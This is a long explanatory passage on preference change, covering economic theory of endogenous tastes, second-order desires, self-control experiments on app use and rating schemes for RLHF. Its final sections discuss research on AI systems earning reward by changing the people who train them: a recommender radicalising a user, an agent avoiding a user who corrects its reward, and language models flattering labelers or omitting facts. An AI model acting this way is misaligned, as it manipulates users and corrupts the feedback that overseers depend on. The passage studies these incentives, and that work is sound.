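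It is tempting to break the tie by pointing out that 10 is more than 9. But viewers' choices can't show this, because, as with Bradley–Terry scores, they reveal only the gap between the two numbers in a row. The bottom row could just as well be 7 and 11, and then B looks like the better thing to feature. A million more comparisons from each group of viewers would measure the two gaps of 4 more precisely without saying anything about whether 10 is more than 9. For that, someone needs a scale that applies across both sets of tastes. (There is also a philosophical question of which of a person's successive selves to serve, which a common scale might not settle.)

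Policymakers face the same problem if they try to change tastes on purpose. *Preferences as policy instrument*, an article from Resources for the Future, gives a hypothetical example in which people would emit 100 tons of a pollutant and a cost-benefit analysis puts the optimum at 60. A government might try to reach 60 by changing what people want instead of by taxing them. But it would be hard to know where to stop, because the figure of 60 was based on the old preferences, and a new analysis could give a different optimum once those preferences changed.

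### Can welfare economics be repaired?

George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977), in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", argued that a change in behavior need not reflect a change in tastes. In their example, a person who listens to a lot of music builds up musical knowledge and experience. She then needs less time to get the same appreciation from music, so she listens more, though her basic taste for music appreciation hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker granted that nobody could prove directly that tastes are stable, but defended the assumption by showing how many puzzles, including addiction and fashion, economists could explain with it.

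For the streaming service, their approach replaces two sets of tastes with one set and two kinds of experience. A is worth 10 to someone experienced in A, and B is worth 9 to someone experienced in B, so a single fixed ranking covers both cases. This makes the comparison meaningful, but the numbers could still be wrong, because choices between A and B by people already experienced in one of them are also consistent with 11 in place of 9. To check the numbers, an economist would need to see people choose between whole histories, such as a childhood of A and a childhood of B, while understanding what each would be like.

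Herbert Gintis (1974) drew more radical conclusions. According to Albert and Hahnel, he argued that economists systematically misestimate welfare when they ignore how consumption and work change people, and that a competitive equilibrium need not be efficient when preferences are endogenous. He also thought there might be many equilibria, so a central planner would have to pick a good one.

Albert and Hahnel agree with the first claim and reject the rest. In their model, satisfaction at time $t$ is $U(C(t); \cdot)$, where $C(t)$ stands for the person's character, skills and values, and the dot for what she consumes and what work she does. $C(t)$ depends on what she consumed and did earlier. A music lesson therefore gives her some enjoyment now and changes how much she will enjoy concerts later. Economists who leave out the second effect get the value of the lesson wrong, much as they once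 undervalued education by ignoring its effect on later earnings.

Albert and Hahnel then assume that people know all this perfectly, including how every purchase will change them. People therefore take the later effects into account when they decide what to buy, and Albert and Hahnel can use the usual proof to show that every equilibrium is still Pareto optimal, judged by people's well-being over their whole lives. Even if there are several equilibria, efficiency doesn't require a planner. Proving that an equilibrium exists takes a further assumption, which rules out certain kinds of increasing returns. They concede that endogenous preferences make this assumption less plausible, since the value of music lessons may grow much faster than their number.

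The repair works only if nothing else distorts the economy. Suppose concert tickets cost more than it costs society to provide a seat. People who foresee this take fewer music lessons, so they grow up enjoying concerts less and buy fewer tickets than the high price alone would explain. Albert and Hahnel prove that in their model such distortions grow over time. The damage is also hard to see, because an economist who surveys these adults will find they don't care much for concerts and conclude they aren't missing much.

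This is perhaps the most useful result in the literature, because it explains how a small bias in what people are offered can become a large one in what they want. But it doesn't supply the missing scale. Albert and Hahnel add up a person's satisfaction across periods in which she has different characters, so their model assumes that someone can compare the 10 with the 9. The assumption of perfect knowledge is also demanding, since the café's customer would need to know how this month's coffee will affect her wants for the rest of her life.

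Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, let people choose their tastes, or at least the worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person compares worldviews partly from where she stands now and partly from where she would stand after changing. In the 2020 online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write the problem as choosing a new worldview $\alpha'$ to maximise

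$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha', z(\alpha')) + \lambda\,U(\alpha, z(\alpha'))$$

Here $\alpha$ is her current worldview and $z(\alpha')$ is what she would do under the new one. The weight on her current worldview is $\lambda$, so it is lower for someone with a more flexible mindset.

Suppose a viewer with B-tastes can choose her tastes as well as what she watches. Staying as she is gives 9. If she switches to A-tastes, she will watch A, which is worth 10 by her new tastes and 5 by her present ones, for a total of $10 - 5\lambda$. She switches if $\lambda$ is below 0.2. A viewer with A-tastes never switches, because changing gives her $9 - 3\lambda$, which is always less than 10. So a flexible enough person can leave a state that she approves of while she is in it. Again, the result depends on the scale. If the bottom row of the table is 7 and 11, flexible viewers switch from A to B instead.

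Unlike the earlier models, this one suggests a way to get evidence about the scale. If people choose their tastes, their choices are some evidence of how they compare different tastes. An observer would still have to separate how much better a person expects her new tastes to be from how much weight she gives her old ones. A bigger problem is that people may rarely choose their tastes. Bowles thinks they mostly acquire them the way they acquire an accent, by spending time around certain people, usually without intending to.

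### Preference pollution

People also acquire tastes they wish they didn't have. In economists' language, a second-order desire like this is a kind of meta-preference, a ranking of one's own possible preferences. In *Preference Pollution*, George (2001) calls a preference "unpreferred" if the person who has it would rather have a different one. He argues that markets produce too many of these by the ordinary economic standard of efficiency, and applies the argument to gambling, consumer credit and sexual behaviour, among other things.

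George (2001), in *Unpreferred Preferences*, argues that because people have no recognised property rights in their own preferences, markets change those preferences for the worse too often and for the better too rarely, as judged by the people themselves. Suppose an advertisement would give a man a craving to gamble and earn a casino £20, but he would pay £50 not to have the craving. If the casino needed his permission, it would have to offer him at least £50, so it wouldn't run the advertisement. Since it doesn't need permission, it runs the advertisement, and the two of them together are £30 worse off. A factory that doesn't pay for its smoke pollutes too much for the same reason. Similarly, a campaign that would make him enjoy exercise might be worth £50 to him, but if its organisers can't charge him for the new taste, they may never run it.

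This argument relies on the man's own view of his craving, so it needs no outside judge to say that gambling is bad. *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences* (George 1998) also argues that meta-preferences do better than models in which a person contains two selves, one of whom restrains the other, because if both selves are rational, it is unclear why an economist should side with the one who wants restraint. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* similarly argues that data on second-order preferences could refine the welfare rankings economists already use, since these preferences show what people identify with and who they want to become.

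Albert and Hahnel suggest what is probably the best objection when they ask why a system that gives people the goods they want shouldn't also give them the desires they want. Markets do sell gym classes, programmes for giving up smoking and software that blocks distracting websites. The man could also pay the casino £30 to leave him alone, which would suit them both, so missing property rights alone don't make the outcome inefficient. George's argument also requires such bargains to be difficult to strike. They do seem difficult in this case, because the man would have to pay every casino in turn and might attract new ones by paying. But how often they are difficult, and for which desires, is an empirical question that the argument about property rights can't settle.

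The evidence on advertising also counts against George, though only weakly. Bowles cites studies which found that personal contact did considerably more than advertising to change which brands of food and soap people bought and which films they saw. But switching soap brands is very different from acquiring a craving, and some of those studies date from the 1950s. Still, friends, families, churches and governments also change what people want without paying for their consent, so George would need to show that markets leave people with more unwanted desires than these do.

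## Can stated choices show which desires a person endorses?

Counting the unwanted desires that markets leave people with requires knowing which desires are unwanted, and choices alone are a poor guide to that. Suppose an app offers two news feeds, one full of outrage and one calm. Ana loves the outrage feed and is glad she does, while Ben feels the same pull but wishes he didn't. They resemble Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts. If each picks outrage over calm 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both of them a reward difference of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and a system trained on Ben's choices will treat him exactly as it would treat Ana.

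More choices or a cleverer formula wouldn't help, because both people make the same choices, and a method that uses only those choices can't tell them apart.

The app could ask Ben which feed is better, but this question is ambiguous. Suppose Ben reports what he wants in 60% of his answers and what he endorses in the other 40%.

| What Ben is reporting | Share of answers | Picks outrage | Fitted difference |
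|---|---|---|---|
| What he wants | 60% | 80% | 1.39 |
| What he endorses | 40% | 10% | −2.20 |
| All answers pooled | 100% | 52% | 0.08 |

The pooled rate is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$, so the reward model predicts that Ben is nearly indifferent between the two feeds. But he is strongly drawn to one and strongly endorses the other.

Engineers can't recover the two rows from the 52%, even if they somehow know the 60–40 split. A campaigner who is usually drawn to the calm feed, but thinks she ought to keep up with what her opponents are doing, might pick outrage in 30% of her answers about what she wants and 85% of her answers about what she endorses. Her pooled rate would also be 52%. A slight change of wording could also reverse Ben's result. If it leads him to report what he endorses in 43% of his answers instead of 40%, the calm feed moves just ahead.

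### Any goal can explain any behaviour

An observer could next look at more of Ben's behavior. He might delete the app every Sunday and reinstall it every Monday, while Ana never does. This would be good evidence that he is conflicted, but only if the observer assumes something about why people delete apps.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a strong version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. They then assume, unrealistically, that an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, and ask whether the observer can work out the reward function.

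The observer can't, because every possible reward function fits. For any reward function there is a planner that produces her actual behaviour from it, if only the planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. Take a woman who opens the outrage feed whenever she can. Here are three explanations that fit everything she does:

- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She is perfectly rational and has never made a mistake.
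- She gets −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. She hates everything she does and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.
- Nothing matters to her at all, and she behaves this way anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, the usual way scientists get rid of silly ones, doesn't get rid of these. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour reproduce it when combined, so together they can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. The three silly explanations need only a few lines beyond that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of about the same complexity in which she wants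 the exact opposite but plans as if her desires were reversed.

A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include facts like this. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. Their results on simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

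This doesn't rule out knowing what other people want. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, which they call normative assumptions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls his bet with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his manner that he holds the winning cards. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. Watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards would normally show which goal she has, but only to someone who already assumes quite a lot about how people like Alice pursue their goals.

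So what would someone have to assume to tell Ana from Ben?

- One option is to assume that people are rational apart from random error. The Bradley–Terry formula does this. It produces a definite answer, but the same one for Ana and Ben.
- Engineers could assume that people have a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present. If Ben picks outrage for right now but calm for tomorrow, the difference measures the bias, provided that his choice for tomorrow is the unbiased one. Armstrong and Mindermann mention earlier work that infers such biases and preferences together.
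- They could assume that people show what they stand behind when they restrict their own future options.
- Or they could assume that people know what they want to want and report it honestly.

Only the first of these is built into ordinary reward learning. The other three are often plausible, but Ben's choices between feeds can't confirm any of them.

### Representing the conflict

A single ranking also can't represent someone like Ben. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised economists for giving each person one preference ordering. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complained that this ordering has to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks should be done and describe what he actually does. Sen added that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for these distinctions.

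Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences", in The Journal of Philosophy (1974), gives one way to write the distinctions down. "Ben prefers outrage to calm" is a statement that could be true or false, so Ben can prefer that it be false. With $O$ for the outrage feed and $C$ for the calm one, his preferences are

$$O \succ C \quad\text{and}\quad (C \succ O) \succ (O \succ C)$$

Ana also has $O \succ C$, but her second preference is the reverse of Ben's. Ben's two preferences are consistent because the first compares two feeds and the second compares two ways he could be.

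It is less clear whether a rational person can have Ben's preferences. If he prefers outrage, he will read it and so get what he prefers. So if he judges possible versions of himself only by what they would read, he should be glad to be as he is. Some plausible assumptions about rationality even imply that a person must prefer the preferences she already has. Ben's preferences make sense only if he cares about something besides which feed he reads, such as his temper at breakfast or what sort of man he is. Most people who complain about their phones do seem to care about such things, but this means that a second-order preference can't be represented just by adding another symbol to a first-order one.

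Sen proposed ranking the possible preference orders themselves. Three feeds (outrage, calm and family photos) have six possible orders. Ben may currently like outrage best, then photos, then calm. He might most want to like calm best and outrage least, but still count liking photos best as progress. A ranking of all six orders can include this intermediate step, which is missing from "Ben wishes he preferred calm". But ten feeds have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice nobody could ask Ben about more than a few of them.

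Jeffrey and Sen show how to describe Ben's conflict, but not how to detect it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, look for evidence in how people choose their future options. In their example, a woman deciding in the morning where to have lunch wants the vegetarian dish, but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. If she picks a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food over one that serves both, she gives up an option and gets nothing in return. A standard economic agent would have no reason to do this, since she could ignore the hamburger.

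Gul and Pesendorfer give each option $x$ two values. One is $u(x)$, its value to her when she can commit in advance, and the other is $v(x)$, how tempting it is. A menu $A$ is then worth

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

At lunchtime she picks whatever has the highest $u + v$. The most tempting item on the menu lowers the menu's value even if she resists it, because resisting takes effort. The same model applies to feeds. Suppose calm tempts no one. Ben and Cara both value calm at 6 and outrage at 2, but outrage tempts Ben with a strength of 5 and Cara with a strength of only 3. Ana values outrage at 6 and calm at 2, and outrage tempts her as strongly as it tempts Ben.

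| | Calm only | Both feeds | Outrage only | Picks from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 6 | Outrage |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 2 | Outrage |
| Cara | 6 | 3 | 2 | Calm |

Ana and Ben make the same choice when they have both feeds, but Ben would give up a lot to have the outrage feed removed and Ana would give up a lot to keep it. Cara never opens the outrage feed, but she would also be better off without it. (To get Ben's 80%, let outrage tempt him with a strength of 5 on four days out of five and 3 on the fifth. Having both feeds is then worth 2.2 to him on average, still far below 6.)

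This improves on choices between feeds, but it also relies on a normative assumption. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that when someone always gives in to temptation, their model predicts the same behaviour as an older one from Strotz, in which her preferences change between morning and lunch. In Strotz's model, taking away the hamburger pleases one self and frustrates the other, so it isn't clearly an improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she has only one self, who is clearly better off. No choice of restaurant could show which model is right about her welfare.

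A preference for a smaller menu also isn't quite a second-order desire. Frankfurt's wanton might avoid the hamburger restaurant only because he wants to be slim for the summer, without caring what sort of desires he has. And we shouldn't always side with what a person wants when planning ahead. A woman with an eating disorder may choose a café where nothing will tempt her to eat. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, her hunger would count as the temptation and her wish to skip lunch as what she really values. Most people, and perhaps she herself after she recovers, would say the opposite.

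Choices between menus can also fail to show which desires a person endorses. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus never gives a result better than both or worse than both, and they acknowledge that this excludes some plausible cases, such as temptations that add up or vary at random. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that the assumption rules out forms of temptation that may matter in applications, and propose weaker conditions. Stovall (2013), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, models someone who expects temptation but doesn't yet know what will be best for her. Such a person has a reason to keep her options open, so Ben may leave the outrage feed installed because there is an election next week, not because he endorses reading it.

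### What people do when they can limit themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, let people choose to restrict the options on their own phones. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones (1,933, according to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction*, 2026) and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

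A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Any change took effect the next day, and people who reached a limit usually couldn't override it immediately, so they had to decide before the temptation arrived. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, this group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people without the feature. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature.

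Some people were also randomly assigned to receive $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. So some of the desire to open these apps seems to come from having opened them recently. When choosing between the $2.50 offer and a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the offer more highly because they wanted to give themselves an incentive to cut down.

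This is good evidence that many people are like Ben about some of their screen time. But the group with limits kept about 84% of its use, so most of these people weren't trying to quit. Someone may fully endorse the first half hour on Instagram and wish she had stopped before the third. She can't express this with a thumbs-up on each post, because she may like the later posts as much as the early ones and object only to how many she saw.

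Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes they observed, because in their model an extra hour today also makes people want more tomorrow. The larger number therefore depends on how they model habits and on the assumption that the use people would have chosen in advance is free of self-control problems. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, the participants had chosen to join a study about screen time, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched their stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without this help.

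### When longer visits mean less

A well-meaning company could still misread this kind of user. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away, whereas a guest who finishes the salad probably wants more.

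Their theoretical model splits a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". After each item, system 1 may automatically consume the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long system 1 is likely to keep the user there.

This example follows their rules. Each item is worth 2 to the user until she has had enough, and nothing after that. Spending the time on something else is worth 1. After each item there is an 80% chance that she would still benefit from another, so on average she gets five worthwhile items and a net gain of 5. If system 1 leads her to take the next item half the time, she sees an average of one more item after she has had enough, which reduces her net gain by 1. The table varies the two probabilities.

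| Chance she still benefits from another | Chance system 1 grabs the next item | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 9 | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 14 | −4 |
| 87.5% | 50% | 9 | 7 |

A company that sees a user's visits lengthen from six items to nine can't tell whether it has raised her welfare from 4 to 7 or lowered it from 4 to 1. If the company then makes the items even harder to resist, she foresees that a visit would leave her worse off by 4 and stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is how someone can be among an app's heaviest users one week and delete her account the next.

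The company in this model wants only to make users happy, but it wrongly assumes that people do what they want. This matters for reward learning because better intentions wouldn't correct that mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues show how even a small amount of data beyond behaviour could help a company work out which kind of content it has. But they stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. As with the woman in the café, this is an assumption about which side to take, and it is more reasonable when the conflicting desire is a craving for crisps than when it is hunger.

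Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected this sort of extra data from 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they gathered the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said of each, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

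Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So for political content, what kept people on the site seems to have differed from what they said they wanted, though 0.18 standard deviations is a small gap.

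Ben could truthfully answer yes to "Do you want to see tweets like this?" because he does want to, or no because he wishes he didn't. Milli and colleagues' question has the same ambiguity as "Which feed is better?", so their survey results may mix the two kinds of answer in unknown proportions. The results therefore don't establish that the ranking served people's desires and the survey recorded what they endorse.

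They also simulated a feed that ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by these answers. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement-based feed, but almost all the reduction in partisanship came from showing people fewer tweets by their political opponents. The tweets were less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards the other side. Some people may well endorse a feed like this. Others might be embarrassed to learn they had asked for it, in which case they had reported another first-order desire, for the pleasure of hearing their own side agree with them. With so few tweets to rank, the simulation may also have had few polite ones by opponents to show.

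### Asking people what they want to want

If the problem is that the question is ambiguous, the app could ask Ben a clearer one, such as "Do you wish you wanted this feed less?" Researchers have proposed training on such answers, which for many people would probably work much better than thumbs-up clicks. But an answer that looks sincere can still mislead in at least two ways.

People may give the answer that sounds best, since few like to admit that they enjoy being angry at strangers. Suppose that 40 of 100 users are like Ben and 60 are like Ana. If all the Bens and a third of the Anas say they wish they wanted outrage less, 60 people say so and 20 of them don't mean it.

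Asking people to give up money for what they say they want can reduce this problem, as Allcott and colleagues did when they had people trade money for time limits. Even then, people might have set limits to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues discuss earlier work which found that such motives, or confusion, can lead people to sign up for commitment devices. They think this is less likely in their own study because participants kept their limits over 12 weeks, valuations of the payment offer indicated even larger self-control problems, and people who used limits also tended to report problems on other measures. These reasons are decent, but an app that asked its users a single free question about their second-order desires would lack this supporting evidence.

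People can also be wrong about their own desires. Frankfurt allowed that a man can want to leave his job and sincerely deny it, and there is no obvious reason he would be more reliable about what he wants to want. Someone who has heard for years that social media is bad for her may believe she wishes she used it less, then feel no relief when she does. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly object to relying on people's own assessments of their values. Those assessments can change with something as trivial as question order, and in one study some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other.

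Still, people have some ability to predict their own habits. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study underestimated their future use by only about 4%, and they correctly predicted how long the effects of the payments would last. But they acted on little of this knowledge. People who knew that payments for cutting down were coming had a reason to start early, since a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. They cut down early by at most 12% of the amount the researchers' model predicted for someone who took this into account. This is a modest argument for asking people about their habits, since in this case their answers were a better guide than their behaviour.

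Even an honest and accurate answer leaves open how developers should use it. This partly depends on why they are asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that the people who rate outputs might have:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. If the designers disagree with a rating, they can simply overrule it.
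- Evidence: raters supply information about some fact, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Designers should take this seriously even when they disagree, but better evidence can outweigh it.
- Authority: raters have a right to help decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public. They don't need to be experts or to have found the correct answer.

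Coyne classifies InstructGPT mainly as extension, since OpenAI selected labelers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. But some of its instructions told labelers to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without saying whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne calls the likely result "fragmentation". Some raters guess at company policy, some use their own judgment and some consider what the public would say, and the reward model averages their ratings. Ben's 52% similarly mixes conflicting answers from one person. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions, each with its own instructions. For Ben, this would mean asking separately which feed he would open now and which he wants to want. The engineers would then record 80% and 10% instead of 52%, and would at least know that the two answers conflict.

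Coyne's distinction also affects who can answer the second question. If a rater's job is to extend the designers' judgement, her own second-order desires are irrelevant. A hired rater can guess what Ben endorses, but her guess is weak evidence, because Ana and Ben make the same choices and she has never met either of them. Ben's own answer is much better evidence, but if it counts only as evidence, a company with years of data about him could decide he is mistaken and overrule him.

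Treating his answer as authoritative would prevent this. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has authority over how a system treats everyone else, but Ben has a much stronger claim to decide what his own feed shows. However, he also seems to exercise this authority when he opens the outrage feed at midnight, so the company would still have to decide whether to follow his survey answer or his taps.

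## Why can training on feedback reward a system for changing the person who gives it?

Ben's taps and his survey answer conflict, but they describe the same person unless the feed changes him. Suppose a year of outrage in his feed changes Ben so that he no longer wishes he wanted anything else, and his taps and answers now agree. A company that judges its feed by his answers will conclude that it serves him much better than before, even though it shows him exactly the same things.

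A system trained on feedback can get a higher score by giving people something they like more, or by changing them so that they like what they get. Training pushes the system towards whatever raises its score, so it can reinforce either one.

Researchers noticed this problem before they had a general model of it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that a system built only to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, journal version 2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues studied programs that earn reward by interfering with how people specify it. In one of their grid worlds, a program is supposed to collect diamonds, but a mistake in its reward function makes rocks valuable. A user corrects the mistake whenever the program passes by, so the program scores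 better on the mistaken function if it avoids the user. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists a version called feedback tampering, in which a system influences the users who train a learned reward model.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues considered a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise if it learns more about its users or if they become more predictable. They call the changes that a learning program causes by its own behaviour, in users or anything else, "auto-induced distributional shift".

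Most of this early work was about how to stop systems from influencing people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) stated the problem in general form and asked what should count as serving someone well when her preferences can change.

### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, which is fine when the reward is the score in a video game.

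A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) lets the person behind the reward change as well. It has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything about her that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
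- $A$ is the set of actions available to the system.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each combination of next state and next cognitive state. An action can therefore change the world, the person or both.
- $R_\theta$ is a reward function, and there is one for every $\theta$.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps the person goes through in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober man has opinions about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk, and he may have different opinions once he is drunk. The scores are whatever a good reward-learning method would currently infer from the person, so they also reflect the person's moods and mistakes.

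In the paper's main example, Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. With his natural preferences, Bob rates a step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates it −100 if the system does nothing and 100 if it shows him more.

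The best policy according to Bob's natural preferences is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he somehow became a conspiracy theorist, but the best policy according to his altered preferences is always to show them, even if he somehow recovered. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

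Most people would side with the natural Bob, but that judgment can't be derived from the numbers. The paper gives the same numbers to Diana, who is lying on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100, while Energised Diana values it at 100 and would want to be nudged even when she is tired. Many people who side with Bob's original preferences would side with Diana's altered ones, or at least hesitate, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

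To say that a system influenced Bob, we also need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system always does nothing. If $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through, then a policy influences her when

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

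This inaction baseline accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. If Bob would have lost interest in football without the system, his losing interest while using it doesn't count as influence. An objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy under it influences the person, so there is no such incentive if even one optimal policy leaves her to develop as she otherwise would have.

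The inaction baseline is often hard to identify, even though it is easy to write down. A recommender has to recommend something, so it isn't obvious what doing nothing would mean. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

"Incentive" here describes an objective and what scores well on it. It doesn't imply that a program wants anything or will behave accordingly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may never learn which kind of influence would raise its score because it has too little data or training, and that a system whose outputs barely affect people may be unable to raise its score by trying to influence them.

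### Whose evaluation counts?

Ordinary training adds up rewards without specifying which version of the person gives them. Each rating still comes from the person at a particular time, so the choice of version is made implicitly. The table shows how much that choice matters over three steps with Bob.

| Who scores the three steps | Do nothing each time | Show conspiracy theories each time |
|---|---|---|
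| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

**Bob as he is at each step.** Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning typically count clicks or other engagement, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. They therefore come close to maximising what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

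$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. The natural Bob scores the first batch of conspiracy theories at −100, but the altered Bob scores each later batch at 100. After one step, showing the theories earns −100 and doing nothing earns 10. After two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and after three they are 100 and 30. So for any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist straight away and keep him one.

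Adding up the scores people give in real time treats the natural Bob's −100 and the altered Bob's 100 as points on a common scale, a comparison that the streaming service's surveys couldn't support either, even though it seems reasonable to let people judge each moment as they live it. A defender of real-time reward might say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad, the natural Bob would have given it a lower score, such as −10,000, to outweigh all the later 100s. But the altered Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and each could keep giving more extreme scores to outweigh the other's, without end.

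**Bob as he is at the end.** In standard RLHF for language models, a labeler reads a whole answer and then compares it with another. If the opening paragraph flatters her, she rates all of it, including the opening paragraph, as someone who has just been flattered. Treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step, Carroll and colleagues match this roughly to final reward:

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

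The argument for this objective is that people often understand things better in retrospect, but it gives no weight to what the person thought beforehand. Influencing Bob raises the reward from 10 to 100 even when the horizon is a single step, because he scores that step after it has changed him. A language model could similarly get higher ratings by flattering labelers, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts.

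The match with RLHF is looser than the one with recommenders. It requires a broad notion of preference change that includes what happens to a labeler as she reads a few paragraphs, and it assumes that she returns to the same starting point before each new answer. The incentive is also to influence the people who give the ratings, who for InstructGPT were contractors rather than users. What influences a contractor may well influence a user too, but that is a separate claim.

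Thumbs-up buttons could produce either objective. If users rate a whole conversation after it ends, their ratings reflect the preferences they have by then, which the conversation may have changed. If they rate every reply and engineers train the system to maximise the total, the result is closer to real-time reward.

**Bob as he was at the start.** Engineers could instead fit a reward model once, before the system has had any chance to influence people, and then train the system to score highly on it over long interactions. This approximates initial reward:

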